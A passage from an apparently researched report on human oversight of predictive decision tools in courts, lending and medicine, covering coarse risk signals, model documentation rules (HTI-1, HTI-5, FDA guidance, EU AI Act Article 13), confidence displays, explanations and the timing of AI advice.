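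Field studies suggest that judges do behave differently, mainly by ignoring the tools more. Kentucky required risk assessments for all pretrial release decisions from 2011. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but Green and Chen report that the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. In their second paper, they describe similar results from Virginia and from Cook County, Illinois. Dreyfuss and Hoong write that risk scores have not improved court outcomes, citing work published between 2019 and 2023 that includes an experiment with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool.

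These overrides do not show that the judges misread the risk. A recommendation to release 90% of defendants depends on the chosen risk threshold, and judges who expect blame for crimes by people they release may prefer a stricter one. Judges may also know things about a defendant that the tool does not use.

Some evidence suggests that the categories themselves affect decisions. In Broward County, Florida, judges penalised black defendants more harshly than white defendants for crossing into a higher risk category, according to research that Green and Chen cite. For Kentucky, one analysis found that the tool had no effect on racial disparities, and another found that it increased them.

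### When less information helps

The best evidence for coarse signals comes from Dreyfuss and Hoong, who argue that hiding the exact probability can improve decisions if people would combine it badly with their own judgment.

Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant has a 35% chance of repaying, while the model's estimate is 55%. The model already uses everything she knows, so the best choice is to follow it and approve. Instead she gives both estimates equal weight, gets 45%, and refuses. Now suppose the bank replaces the number with a signal that shows only whether the estimate is above 50%. She sees that it is, and she knows that such applicants repay 75% of the time. She averages 35% and 75%, gets 55%, and approves. The signal groups a marginal applicant with stronger ones, which offsets her habit of giving the model too little weight.

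The yes-or-no signal can also backfire. If her own estimate is 20% and the model's is 95%, seeing the exact number raises her estimate to 57.5% and she approves. With the yes-or-no signal, she gets 47.5% and refuses a very good applicant. Whether the signal helps overall depends on how often each kind of case comes up.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows the officer's own estimate, and she departs from correct probabilistic reasoning, some yes-or-no signal always works better than the full probability. If she reasons correctly, it is best to show her the full probability. In practice, the designer does not know her estimate. They show that a good threshold is then approximately C / (B + C), the threshold from above, which a person with only the model's output would use. The approximation works well when small changes to the threshold do not greatly change who follows the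 signal, and when the people who follow it have cases similar to everyone else's.

They tested this in October and November 2024 with 149 US loan specialists, who had 12 years of experience on average. The specialists reviewed simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender, which knew whether each applicant had repaid on time. The estimates came from a model with an AUC of 0.79, trained on the lender's data. After ten practice decisions, each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. They earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct approval or refusal, so both kinds of error cost them the same and the theory's threshold was 50%.

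| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Probability of repayment, 0 to 100 | 69.8% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

The signal at 50% raised accuracy by 4 percentage points over the full probability and by 6 points over no AI. After adjusting for differences between the applications, the first gain fell to 2.9 points but was still statistically significant. The full probability was not significantly better than no AI. The improvement in accuracy with the 50% signal came mainly from specialists approving creditworthy applicants they would otherwise have refused. Specialists were also about 7% faster with this signal than with the full probability.

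The signals at 30% and 70% were equally simple but did no better than having no AI, so simplicity alone does not explain this result. A vendor who picks thresholds by convention can't assume the same benefit. The specialists might not have picked the best threshold either. When Dreyfuss and Hoong asked which they preferred, many chose one above 50%, which would have been a mistake in the experiment but is a sensible habit in a bank where a default costs much more than a refused customer.

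The experiment was also unusually favourable to following the model. The model had all the information on the application, and Dreyfuss and Hoong found that the specialists' own judgments added nothing useful to its estimate. Someone who always followed it would have been right 82% of the time, well above the accuracy in any of the five conditions. Overrides therefore lowered accuracy on average, so a signal that discouraged them was bound to appear helpful. A loan officer may have relevant information that the model lacks, such as news that a bakery has just lost its largest customer.

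The experiment also did not test whether the specialists, who made better decisions with the signal, could detect a faulty model. If the model had begun to overrate applicants who later defaulted, a display that made people follow it more closely could have increased the damage. The specialists also had information that few users get. Before each set of decisions, they learned what share of applicants repaid and how accurate the model was, including how often each yes-or-no answer was right, and they could look this up again at any time. The study therefore does not support showing a label like "high risk" without this information.

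Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which people have information that the AI lacks. A related entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists register trials in advance, describes a study of 200 to 300 loan specialists that compares personalised thresholds with a common one. Dreyfuss and Hoong's statistical model predicts that personalising would add another 2.5 points. The theoretical paper *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) shows that biased reasoning is hardest to correct with this approach in the decisions where information is most valuable.

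### Bands that state a frequency

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found no such advantage for coarse signals. Their participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o, a language model whose probabilities the researchers had calibrated. Unlike the loan specialists, participants could look things up, and in a first round they reported doing so for 64% of statements. When the AI's estimate was 50%, and so favored neither answer, they were still right about 62% of the time.

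In the second round, about 2,000 people each judged statements using several displays. One display sorted the AI's estimates into three bands, like a traffic light, but labelled each band with its average probability (24%, 57% or 81%) instead of a colour. Participants were right 72.5% of the time with the three bands, 72.3% with the exact probability and 68.9% without the AI's estimates.

The bands lowered accuracy so little because, within each one, participants' accuracy rose or fell almost in a straight line with the displayed probability, so replacing several probabilities with their average left overall accuracy nearly unchanged. Wider bands would have lowered it more, as happened with the display without the AI's estimates, which was in effect a single band showing only that 65% of all statements were true.

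Agarwal and colleagues point to what people knew as an important difference between the two studies. The loan specialists had only some of the information available to the model, while the fact-checkers had some that the model lacked. But the loan specialists were also professionals and the fact-checkers were online participants, so the comparison does not settle whether the difference in information mattered.

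The three-band display still showed a number, which is its most useful feature for checking a model. A user who sees "81%" on 100 statements and later learns that only 60 were true has good reason to doubt the display. Agarwal and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from simplifying the display this far, but they did not test whether participants would notice a wrong number.

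## The documentation that reaches the user

A physician can compare a figure such as "81%" with outcomes, but she can't learn from it which patients the developer tested the model on or when the model tends to fail. Those facts are usually in documents that other people read.

Suppose a developer finds that its sepsis model catches 70% of cases in patients over 65 but only 40% in patients under 40. The table shows what happens to this finding between the developer and the ward.

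| Stage | Who writes it | What is left of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Validation report | Developer | Sensitivity for each age group, with the number of cases |
| Regulatory summary | Developer, for the regulator to publish | Overall sensitivity of 65% |
| Model card | Developer | "May be less reliable in younger adults" |
| Hospital record | Hospital committee | One alert threshold for all ages |
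| Screen | Software | A score of 22 and no alert |

A physician treating a 30-year-old sees a sepsis score of 22 and no alert. Her screen doesn't show that the model misses most sepsis cases in patients of that age.

Clinicians can't read a 60-page validation report on a ward round, so each author shortens the document and has to guess which details the next reader will need. Some documents may also be missing. Software that doesn't count as a medical device has no regulatory summary, and a hospital that builds its own model may never write a model card. If the developer never compared age groups, none of the documents can report how the model's performance differs between them.

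### HTI-1 and the 31 source attributes

A model card is a short, standard description of a model's purpose, data and performance. In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) made something similar compulsory for certified medical records software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

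The requirement came from HTI-1, a rule that ONC (2024) published in January 2024. Developers could certify under either the old decision-support standard or the new one until the end of that year, and only under the new one from January 2025 (ONC, *Overview and Key Dates*, 2024). The new standard required developers to provide 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied with their software.

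They did not have to fill in all 31 attributes. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) lists the ones the software could show as "not available".

| Subject | Attributes | Could be unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and type of output | 4 | 0 |
| Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | 4 | 0 |
| Uses to avoid, known risks and limits | 2 | 0 |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | 0 |
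| Steps taken to make the model fair | 2 | 0 |
| External validation: where, by whom, on whom and how | 4 | 4 |
| Measured performance | 5 | 3 |
| Monitoring and local results | 4 | 2 |
| Updates and corrections | 2 | 2 |

The 11 optional attributes include most of what a user needs to check a model. Developers had to report a model's measured performance on test data from the same source as its training data, but they could leave out results on data from elsewhere, accuracy on the hospital's own patients, and evidence of any effect on patients. A developer could therefore comply without reporting any evidence from outside its own data. ONC also did not specify which measure of validity to report, so a developer could report an AUC and omit calibration.

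The gaps were at least visible. A hospital that reads "external validation: not available" can ask the vendor why or test the model itself. Buyers of the first Epic Sepsis Model, which outside researchers criticised as opaque, had no such standard list.

HTI-1 also left it to the hospital to bring the attributes to clinicians' attention. The software had to give "a limited set of identified users" access to them in plain language, but it did not have to show them beside the score, so they could be in a menu that a ward physician never opened. The rule required attributes only for tools that the developer of the records software supplied, so a model that a hospital built or bought elsewhere might have none.

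### HTI-5 and the arguments over removal

On 26 October 2026, ONC finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes the source attributes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it cuts 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven. The decision-support criterion is one of the seven, and it remains without its main transparency provisions. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers no longer have to supply the attributes, manage the risks of their predictive tools, or regularly review either.

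Most of HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026 and a few provisions on 1 January 2027, according to the US Government Accountability Office's review *Department of Health and Human Services*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the change to predictive tools takes effect on the December date. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had also scheduled it for the rule's general effective date.

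According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

The claim about clinicians is plausible. A physician deciding whether to give antibiotics has little use for the name of the model's funder, and she could not use even a perfect card to check whether today's alert is right. But low use at the bedside is weak evidence that the cards were useless, because HTI-1 never required developers to show them there. A large majority of public comments on HTI-5 opposed the removal, and some commenters argued that the cards were mainly for hospital staff responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. These staff might open a card only twice, before buying a tool and after something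 goes wrong, but their decisions on either occasion could affect thousands of patients.

The cost argument is hard to assess because ONC's estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule. Pennic gives the annual equivalent as $108.1 million. Much of the saving may come from the 14 criteria that ONC abolished, so the total doesn't show how much developers spent on source attributes. ONC also argues in the text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that cheaper certification will bring more competitors into the market and give health care providers more choice. More choice is a benefit, but hospitals can use it better if they can compare rival models on the same list of facts.

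The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of medical records software, welcomed several of the rule's changes while it was still evaluating the text, but it did not single out the source attributes.

After the change, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing all 31 attributes into purchase agreements and requiring them again with each model update. A large hospital system could probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

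Auditors need records too. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, AI helps to decide whether the US public insurance programme will pay for certain treatments in six states. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue to obtain records of how the pilot was going. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. This does not prove that the software was wrong in those cases, since reviewers can be too generous and the system may have passed on doubtful cases by design. But an individual reviewer would see only her own cases, and a patient only one. Auditors need the totals to ask whether the software approves too few requests, which means that someone must record them and make them available.

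HTI-5 will probably change little on the physician's screen. It affects her indirectly, because the people who choose her hospital's software and set its thresholds may know less about the software.

### The FDA's independent-review test

ONC's third reason, that the FDA looks after safety, works only for software that the FDA reviews. The agency regulates medical devices, and since 2016 US law has excluded some decision support from that category. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

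1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing her judgment.
4. It is intended to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

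The first two conditions concern the data. For example, a single blood glucose result is information, but a continuous series of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses that pattern is a device. Only the fourth condition concerns oversight, because it leaves software unregulated on the grounds that a human can check it.

To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell professionals what the software is for, which patients it is meant for, what inputs it needs, and how it was built and tested. The description should let them judge whether the patients in the data resemble their own, and where the software performs poorly or has not been tested. For each patient, the software should also show relevant facts and any missing or unexpected inputs. The agency asks for plain language, with the most important information first, even if the algorithm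 is proprietary.

One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatment options for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. It names the clinical guidelines it follows, shows how the patient meets their criteria, and reports whether any expected data are missing. A kidney specialist can open the guideline, compare it with the chart and reach her own conclusion without knowing how often the software is right. If the software has misread a laboratory value, she can find the mistake.

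A statistical model is harder to review in this way. Suppose a program combines 80 facts from a patient's record into a 34% risk of readmission. The physician can confirm that the inputs are correct and read a summary of the validation study, but she cannot work out for herself that the answer should be 34% instead of 20%. Her evidence about the model comes from other hospitals' patients and may not apply to hers. The FDA accepts that software based on statistical modelling or AI can be exempt if the developer describes the method well enough. The law's phrase "independently review the basis" therefore covers both this physician and the kidney specialist, although only the specialist can reconstruct the recommendation.

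The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time for a review. On this reading, a sepsis alert that calls for immediate treatment is a medical device. The FDA also says that automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because no prompt appeared.

The guidance does not give a precise time limit. A program that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape enforcement if it predicts future risk in general, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, to help with preoperative planning, can also escape enforcement. A forecast that a ward patient will deteriorate within three days falls between these examples. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from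 FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved the exclusion of urgent uses from the third condition to the fourth without settling which decisions count as urgent.

The 2026 guidance also addresses software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still considers a specific diagnosis or instruction to fail the third condition, but it does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to add bad options just to make a list. But the professional may have no alternatives on the screen to compare, so the explanation beside the recommendation matters more.

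The test gives developers some reason to explain how their software works, even after HTI-5, because a product that gives users too little information risks being treated as a device. But the guidance is not binding, and the condition depends on what the developer intends users to be able to do. The FDA suggests that developers may need usability tests "in some cases". A developer can satisfy the recommendations even if physicians on a busy ward never carry out the review that justified the exemption.

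Treating software for urgent decisions as a medical device lets the FDA demand evidence before the product is sold, which is a better safeguard than a hurried reading of the label. But this solves only part of this problem, because the physician who receives the alert still has no more time to check it.

### Public summaries of cleared devices

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA publishes a summary of each successful application, and hospitals often have no other official account of the evidence.

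These summaries leave out a lot. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined documents for 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, and 81.6% did not report their age. Fewer than half gave detailed results of performance studies, and only 1.9% linked to a scientific publication on safety and efficacy.

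An earlier analysis, *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu and colleagues, 2021), examined the public documents for 130 devices. For 93 of them, the documents did not report an evaluation at more than one site, even though accuracy can vary between hospitals, as it did for the Epic Sepsis Model. For 59, the documents omitted the number of patients or images in the evaluation.

A device's public summary may omit evidence that the FDA saw in the longer, confidential application. For example, a company may have tested its device at five hospitals without mentioning this in public. The FDA can consider those tests in its decision, but a hospital with only the summary cannot tell an unreported test from one that never happened. If the summary omits patients' ages, a children's hospital cannot tell whether the device has ever been tried on a child.

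### Instructions for use under the EU AI Act

The European Union is moving towards compulsory disclosure, while the United States is moving away from it. Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which does not yet apply, requires developers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions for use. These systems include many AI medical devices and systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness.

The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy that deployers can expect, and the circumstances that could reduce it. They must also cover foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, developers must report performance for particular groups of people, describe the input data and the data used for training and testing, and explain how to interpret the output. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures, the system's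 expected lifetime and its maintenance.

Much of this resembles the 31 source attributes, but Article 13 puts more emphasis on how the system is used. A developer has to explain what a score of 40 means as well as how the model performed in tests. But the phrase "where appropriate" leaves room for argument about whether the developer must report subgroup results, and the article does not require the developer to measure accuracy at each hospital that buys the system.

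The instructions go to the deployer, usually the hospital or bank. Under Article 13, the information must be concise, complete, correct and clear, but complete instructions for a complicated model may run to dozens of pages. Physicians depend on the hospital, whose own duties come under Article 26, to pass on the half-page that is useful to them. A developer can comply fully with Article 13 even if the physician never sees the instructions.

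### INFLUENCE and the intended purpose

The intended purpose stated on a model card can determine whether a correct prediction is useful or harmful. INFLUENCE, a tool that Dutch researchers built from national cancer registry data, estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in or near the treated breast within five years of treatment. It is meant to help plan follow-up, so that women at low risk can have fewer check-ups and women at high risk can have more.

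The tool's inputs include the treatments a woman has received, such as radiotherapy. An oncologist who has not yet decided on treatment could easily enter the same patient twice, with and without radiotherapy, and read the difference in risk as the benefit of radiotherapy. The tool is not intended for this use, and the estimated benefit can be badly wrong even if both risks are perfectly calibrated.

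An invented example of 200 women who look identical to the tool shows why. Half have aggressive tumours and half have mild ones, a difference that their doctors noticed but the tool does not record. Radiotherapy halves every woman's risk, from 12% to 6% for aggressive tumours and from 4% to 2% for mild ones. The doctors gave radiotherapy to 80 of the women with aggressive tumours and 20 of those with mild ones.

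| | Aggressive tumours | Mild tumours | Expected recurrences | Risk shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy | 80 women at 6% | 20 women at 2% | 4.8 + 0.4 = 5.2 | 5.2% |
| No radiotherapy | 20 women at 12% | 80 women at 4% | 2.4 + 3.2 = 5.6 | 5.6% |

The tool would show risks of 5.2% with radiotherapy and 5.6% without it. Both match what happened to the women in each group, so the tool is well calibrated and suitable for planning their follow-up. An oncologist who compared the two numbers would conclude that radiotherapy barely helps, although it halves the risk.

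She could not find this mistake by checking the patient's details, and a larger validation study of the usual kind would not reveal it either. She needs to know that the tool describes women who have already had their treatment and does not predict what would happen if she changed it. HTI-1 had an attribute for uses to avoid, and Article 13 requires a statement of intended purpose, so the warning could go in either. She would be more likely to see it beside the radiotherapy box on the screen, in a line such as "Enter treatment already given. Do not use to choose treatment."

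## Confidence displays, explanations and the order of advice

A warning beside the radiotherapy box can work because it appears on a screen the oncologist already uses. Designers can also use that screen to show a confidence figure or the reasons for an output. They can also decide whether she sees the model's advice before or after she forms her own view.

Users can make mistakes by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). A display that makes people more suspicious of all advice reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, so it may leave accuracy unchanged. A display helps people check advice only if it widens the gap between how often they accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

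### Confidence figures and uncertainty ranges

A confidence figure estimates the chance that an output is right. It is meant to show people which cases most need checking, which matters when there are too many to check properly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating, and preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the system's weaknesses.

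Displaying a model's confidence improves decisions only if the user does better than the model on the cases it marks as doubtful. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence for 60 of 100 scans and 55% for the other 40, and both figures are calibrated. Working alone, a radiologist is right on 80% of the 60 scans and 70% of the 40. She follows the model whenever its stated confidence is higher than her own accuracy on such scans, so she follows it on the 60 and uses her own judgment on the 40.

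| Confidence on the screen | The 60 scans | The 40 scans | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated: 95% and 55% | Follows the model, 57 right | Uses her own judgment, 28 right | 85 |
| Too high: 95% and 90% | Follows the model, 57 right | Follows the model, 22 right | 79 |
| Too low: 65% and 55% | Uses her own judgment, 48 right | Uses her own judgment, 28 right | 76 |

The model alone would get 79 right and the radiologist alone 76. If the model's confidence figures are calibrated, she does better than either. If they are too high, she copies the model, and if they are too low, she gains nothing from it.

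Even calibrated figures would not help if she found the same 40 scans as hard as the model did. If she got only half of them right, using her own judgment on those scans would give her 77 correct answers overall, fewer than if she had followed the model every time. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which users also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence, and their decisions did not improve. The results are better in some medical work. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a study by Tschandl and colleagues in which diagnoses were more accurate when AI assistance included confidence scores than when it did not.

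*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) tested inaccurate confidence figures. Participants who saw an underconfident AI rejected more of its advice than those who saw a calibrated one, and gained less accuracy from it. A user can't tell from the screen that a displayed 65% should be 95%.

People also respond to an AI's stated confidence whether or not it is justified. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low, a small but statistically significant difference. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes research in which verbally hedged answers lowered users' confidence and made them accept less advice, without making them more accurate.

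An uncertainty range shows how firmly the data support an estimate. A 34% risk of sepsis with a range of 30–38% rests on much better evidence than 34% with a range of 10–60%, and a physician might reasonably order another test in the second case. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work suggesting that people decide better with a range than with a single number. But a range covers only the sources of uncertainty that the developer included in the calculation. A model trained on adults could give a narrow range for a child and be badly wrong.

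### Explanations

An explanation should let the user check whether the model reached its output for a good reason. For images, it is usually a heat map of the regions that most influenced the output. For records and loan applications, it is often a list of the most influential inputs, much like the reasons a US lender must give a refused applicant. Language models generate explanations in sentences.

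Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested heat maps with models they had deliberately biased in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Clinicians diagnosed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with and without AI. According to OR Manager's *Study* (2023), the 457 participants included physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Half of them saw explanations along with the AI's decisions.

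Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that, compared with no AI, diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a standard model and explanations and 11.3 points lower with a biased model. Explanations did not significantly reduce this harm, even though they showed signs of the bias. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

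To use that clue, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density has little to do with respiratory failure, and discount a diagnosis that might have looked reasonable. A heat map over the right area is even harder to interpret, because it can show that part of the lung influenced the output but not whether the model misclassified fluid there as an infection.

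Later research on heat maps is not much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heat maps and other highlighting methods tended to improve clinicians' impressions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations that showed similar past cases or used recognisable medical concepts did better in several studies, although the reviewers consider the evidence fragile. They excluded another 90 articles because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

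Explanations often raise confidence without raising accuracy. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), sixteen kidney specialists and obstetricians who used an interpretable AI aid became significantly more confident in their decisions but not significantly more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured the effects of the AI's answer and its explanation separately. Participants got 37.0% of a difficult task right alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation. They would have done much better by copying the AI, which the researchers had told them was right about 76% of the time.

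### Written reasons from language models

Written reasons are easier to read than heat maps, and a physician can compare them with the patient's record. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such written explanations on 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan, answering in free text. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

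| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain of 12.2 points was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but the results suggest this only in comparison with the ranked list. The list may have looked complete and discouraged radiologists from thinking of a sixth possibility. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with hardly any explanation.

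Some of the gain also came from better advice. The model gave the right diagnosis in 16 cases when prompted for step-by-step reasons, compared with 15 with the plain prompt. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect. They argue that this restriction removes the cases in which help mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasons. The experiment is good evidence that the format of advice matters, but weaker evidence that reading the reasons helps radiologists check the advice.

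Many radiologists in the step-by-step group seem not to have checked the explanations closely. When the diagnosis was correct, the group followed it 91% of the time if the explanation was also correct and 94% if the explanation contained errors. In one case, GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a melanoma that had spread from the eye. Its explanation listed the surgical removal of the eye under "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description gave no result from the tissue.

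### Why a plausible explanation proves little

An explanation is evidence for an output only if such explanations are more common for right outputs than for wrong ones. Imagine a language model that is right in 80% of cases. Its reasons sound plausible for 95% of its right answers and for 90% of its wrong ones, since it can write fluently about either. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer with plausible reasons is right is

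0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.81,

so reading the explanation has moved the physician from 80% to 81%.

Now suppose she checks the stated facts against the patient's chart, and they match for 95% of right answers but only 40% of wrong ones. The chance that the answer is right rises to 90% if the facts match and falls to 25% if they don't. The explanation is now useful because it gave her something to check, though the evidence came from the chart.

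Even a factually correct explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge research in which models' explanations did not reflect the basis of their decisions. Such explanations are a poor guide to whether the model's method will work on the next patient.

Users may also treat an explanation that matches their own thinking as confirmation. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score, and then an explanation of the uncertainty. In four instances, an expert became more confident in a wrong prediction because the explanation matched the expert's own reasons for doubt. Five people are too few to measure how common this is.

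Explanations seem to be more useful when they show where a model is likely to fail. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which this kind of explanation did more than generic reasoning to improve decisions about when to rely on AI. For a sepsis score, the warning "no blood count yet, score unreliable" may therefore be more useful than a list of the ten most influential vital signs.

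### Judging before or after the advice

Cognitive forcing makes users commit to their own judgment before they see the system's. A physician who has written down "pneumonia" and then sees "heart failure" knows she has a disagreement to resolve. If she had seen "heart failure" first, she might have looked mainly for signs of it and never considered pneumonia.

Earlier work found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* suggests that cognitive forcing works by giving people time to think of alternatives before the AI's answer dominates. It recommends that users write down at least one alternative and ask what observation would show the AI to be wrong. Experiments have not yet tested the predictions of this proposed framework.

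*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with advice that they were told came from either an AI system or a radiologist. Wrong advice misled them whichever source they were given, and it misled non-radiologists more than radiologists. Physicians usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can show its answer next to the X-ray from the start.

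Judging first did not produce better results in a direct comparison. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) had 70 US physicians work through up to six difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the beginning. The other answered alone, then pasted its answers into the AI and received a comparison of the two opinions. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps.

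Physicians who answered before seeing any AI output scored 75% on average, then 82% after the AI's second opinion. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% was not statistically significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group with the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software with a similar pattern, in which suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had.

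These results depend on how good the advice was. Because the AI alone scored about as well as either group, anything that drew physicians towards its answers was likely to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their experiment does not measure how well each order protects patients from a bad recommendation. A hospital might show the advice first if its model is reliable and it wants the highest average score, but it has more reason to make physicians judge first if it relies on them to catch an unreliable model's errors.

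In this experiment, the researchers told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but judging by the transcripts, its opinion seemed to borrow from that answer. When this happens, agreement between the AI and the physician is weaker evidence that they are right than it appears. Software can prevent this by withholding the physician's answer until the model has produced its own.

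Patients may prefer physicians to make their own assessment before consulting AI, although this order is slower. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people were averse to physicians using AI for diagnosis, but this aversion disappeared when the physician consulted the AI only after assessing the patient independently.

### Rejecting correct advice

People who commit to an answer may refuse to change it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists, who had 15 years of experience on average, to classify 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The dermatologists then saw an AI system's advice and could revise their answers.

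In 1,384 instances, a dermatologist was wrong at first and the advice was right. The dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 of these (10%). In another 569 instances, the dermatologist was right at first and the advice was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 (86%).

People who ignored all advice would have scored 100% on the second figure, so a high value doesn't by itself show good oversight. The advice corrected 139 wrong answers and made 82 correct answers wrong. That is a net gain of 57 out of about 5,350, or the one-point improvement in accuracy that Küper and colleagues report. Accepting every piece of advice would have corrected 1,384 answers and made 569 wrong, for a gain of about 15 points. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less.

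Every dermatologist in the study made a judgment before seeing the algorithm's advice, so the study doesn't show whether that order made them reluctant to change their minds. No patients were at risk, and the dermatologists weren't paid for accuracy. Still, the result suggests that a hospital measuring oversight by how many wrong outputs people reject also needs to count the correct ones they reject.

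### Training, warnings and nudges

Training is the usual remedy when a display does not work well enough. Ihsan Qazi's group at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran three randomised trials with physicians who had been trained to use AI.

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians completed up to six written cases. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The trial had no group without training in using language models, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from training.

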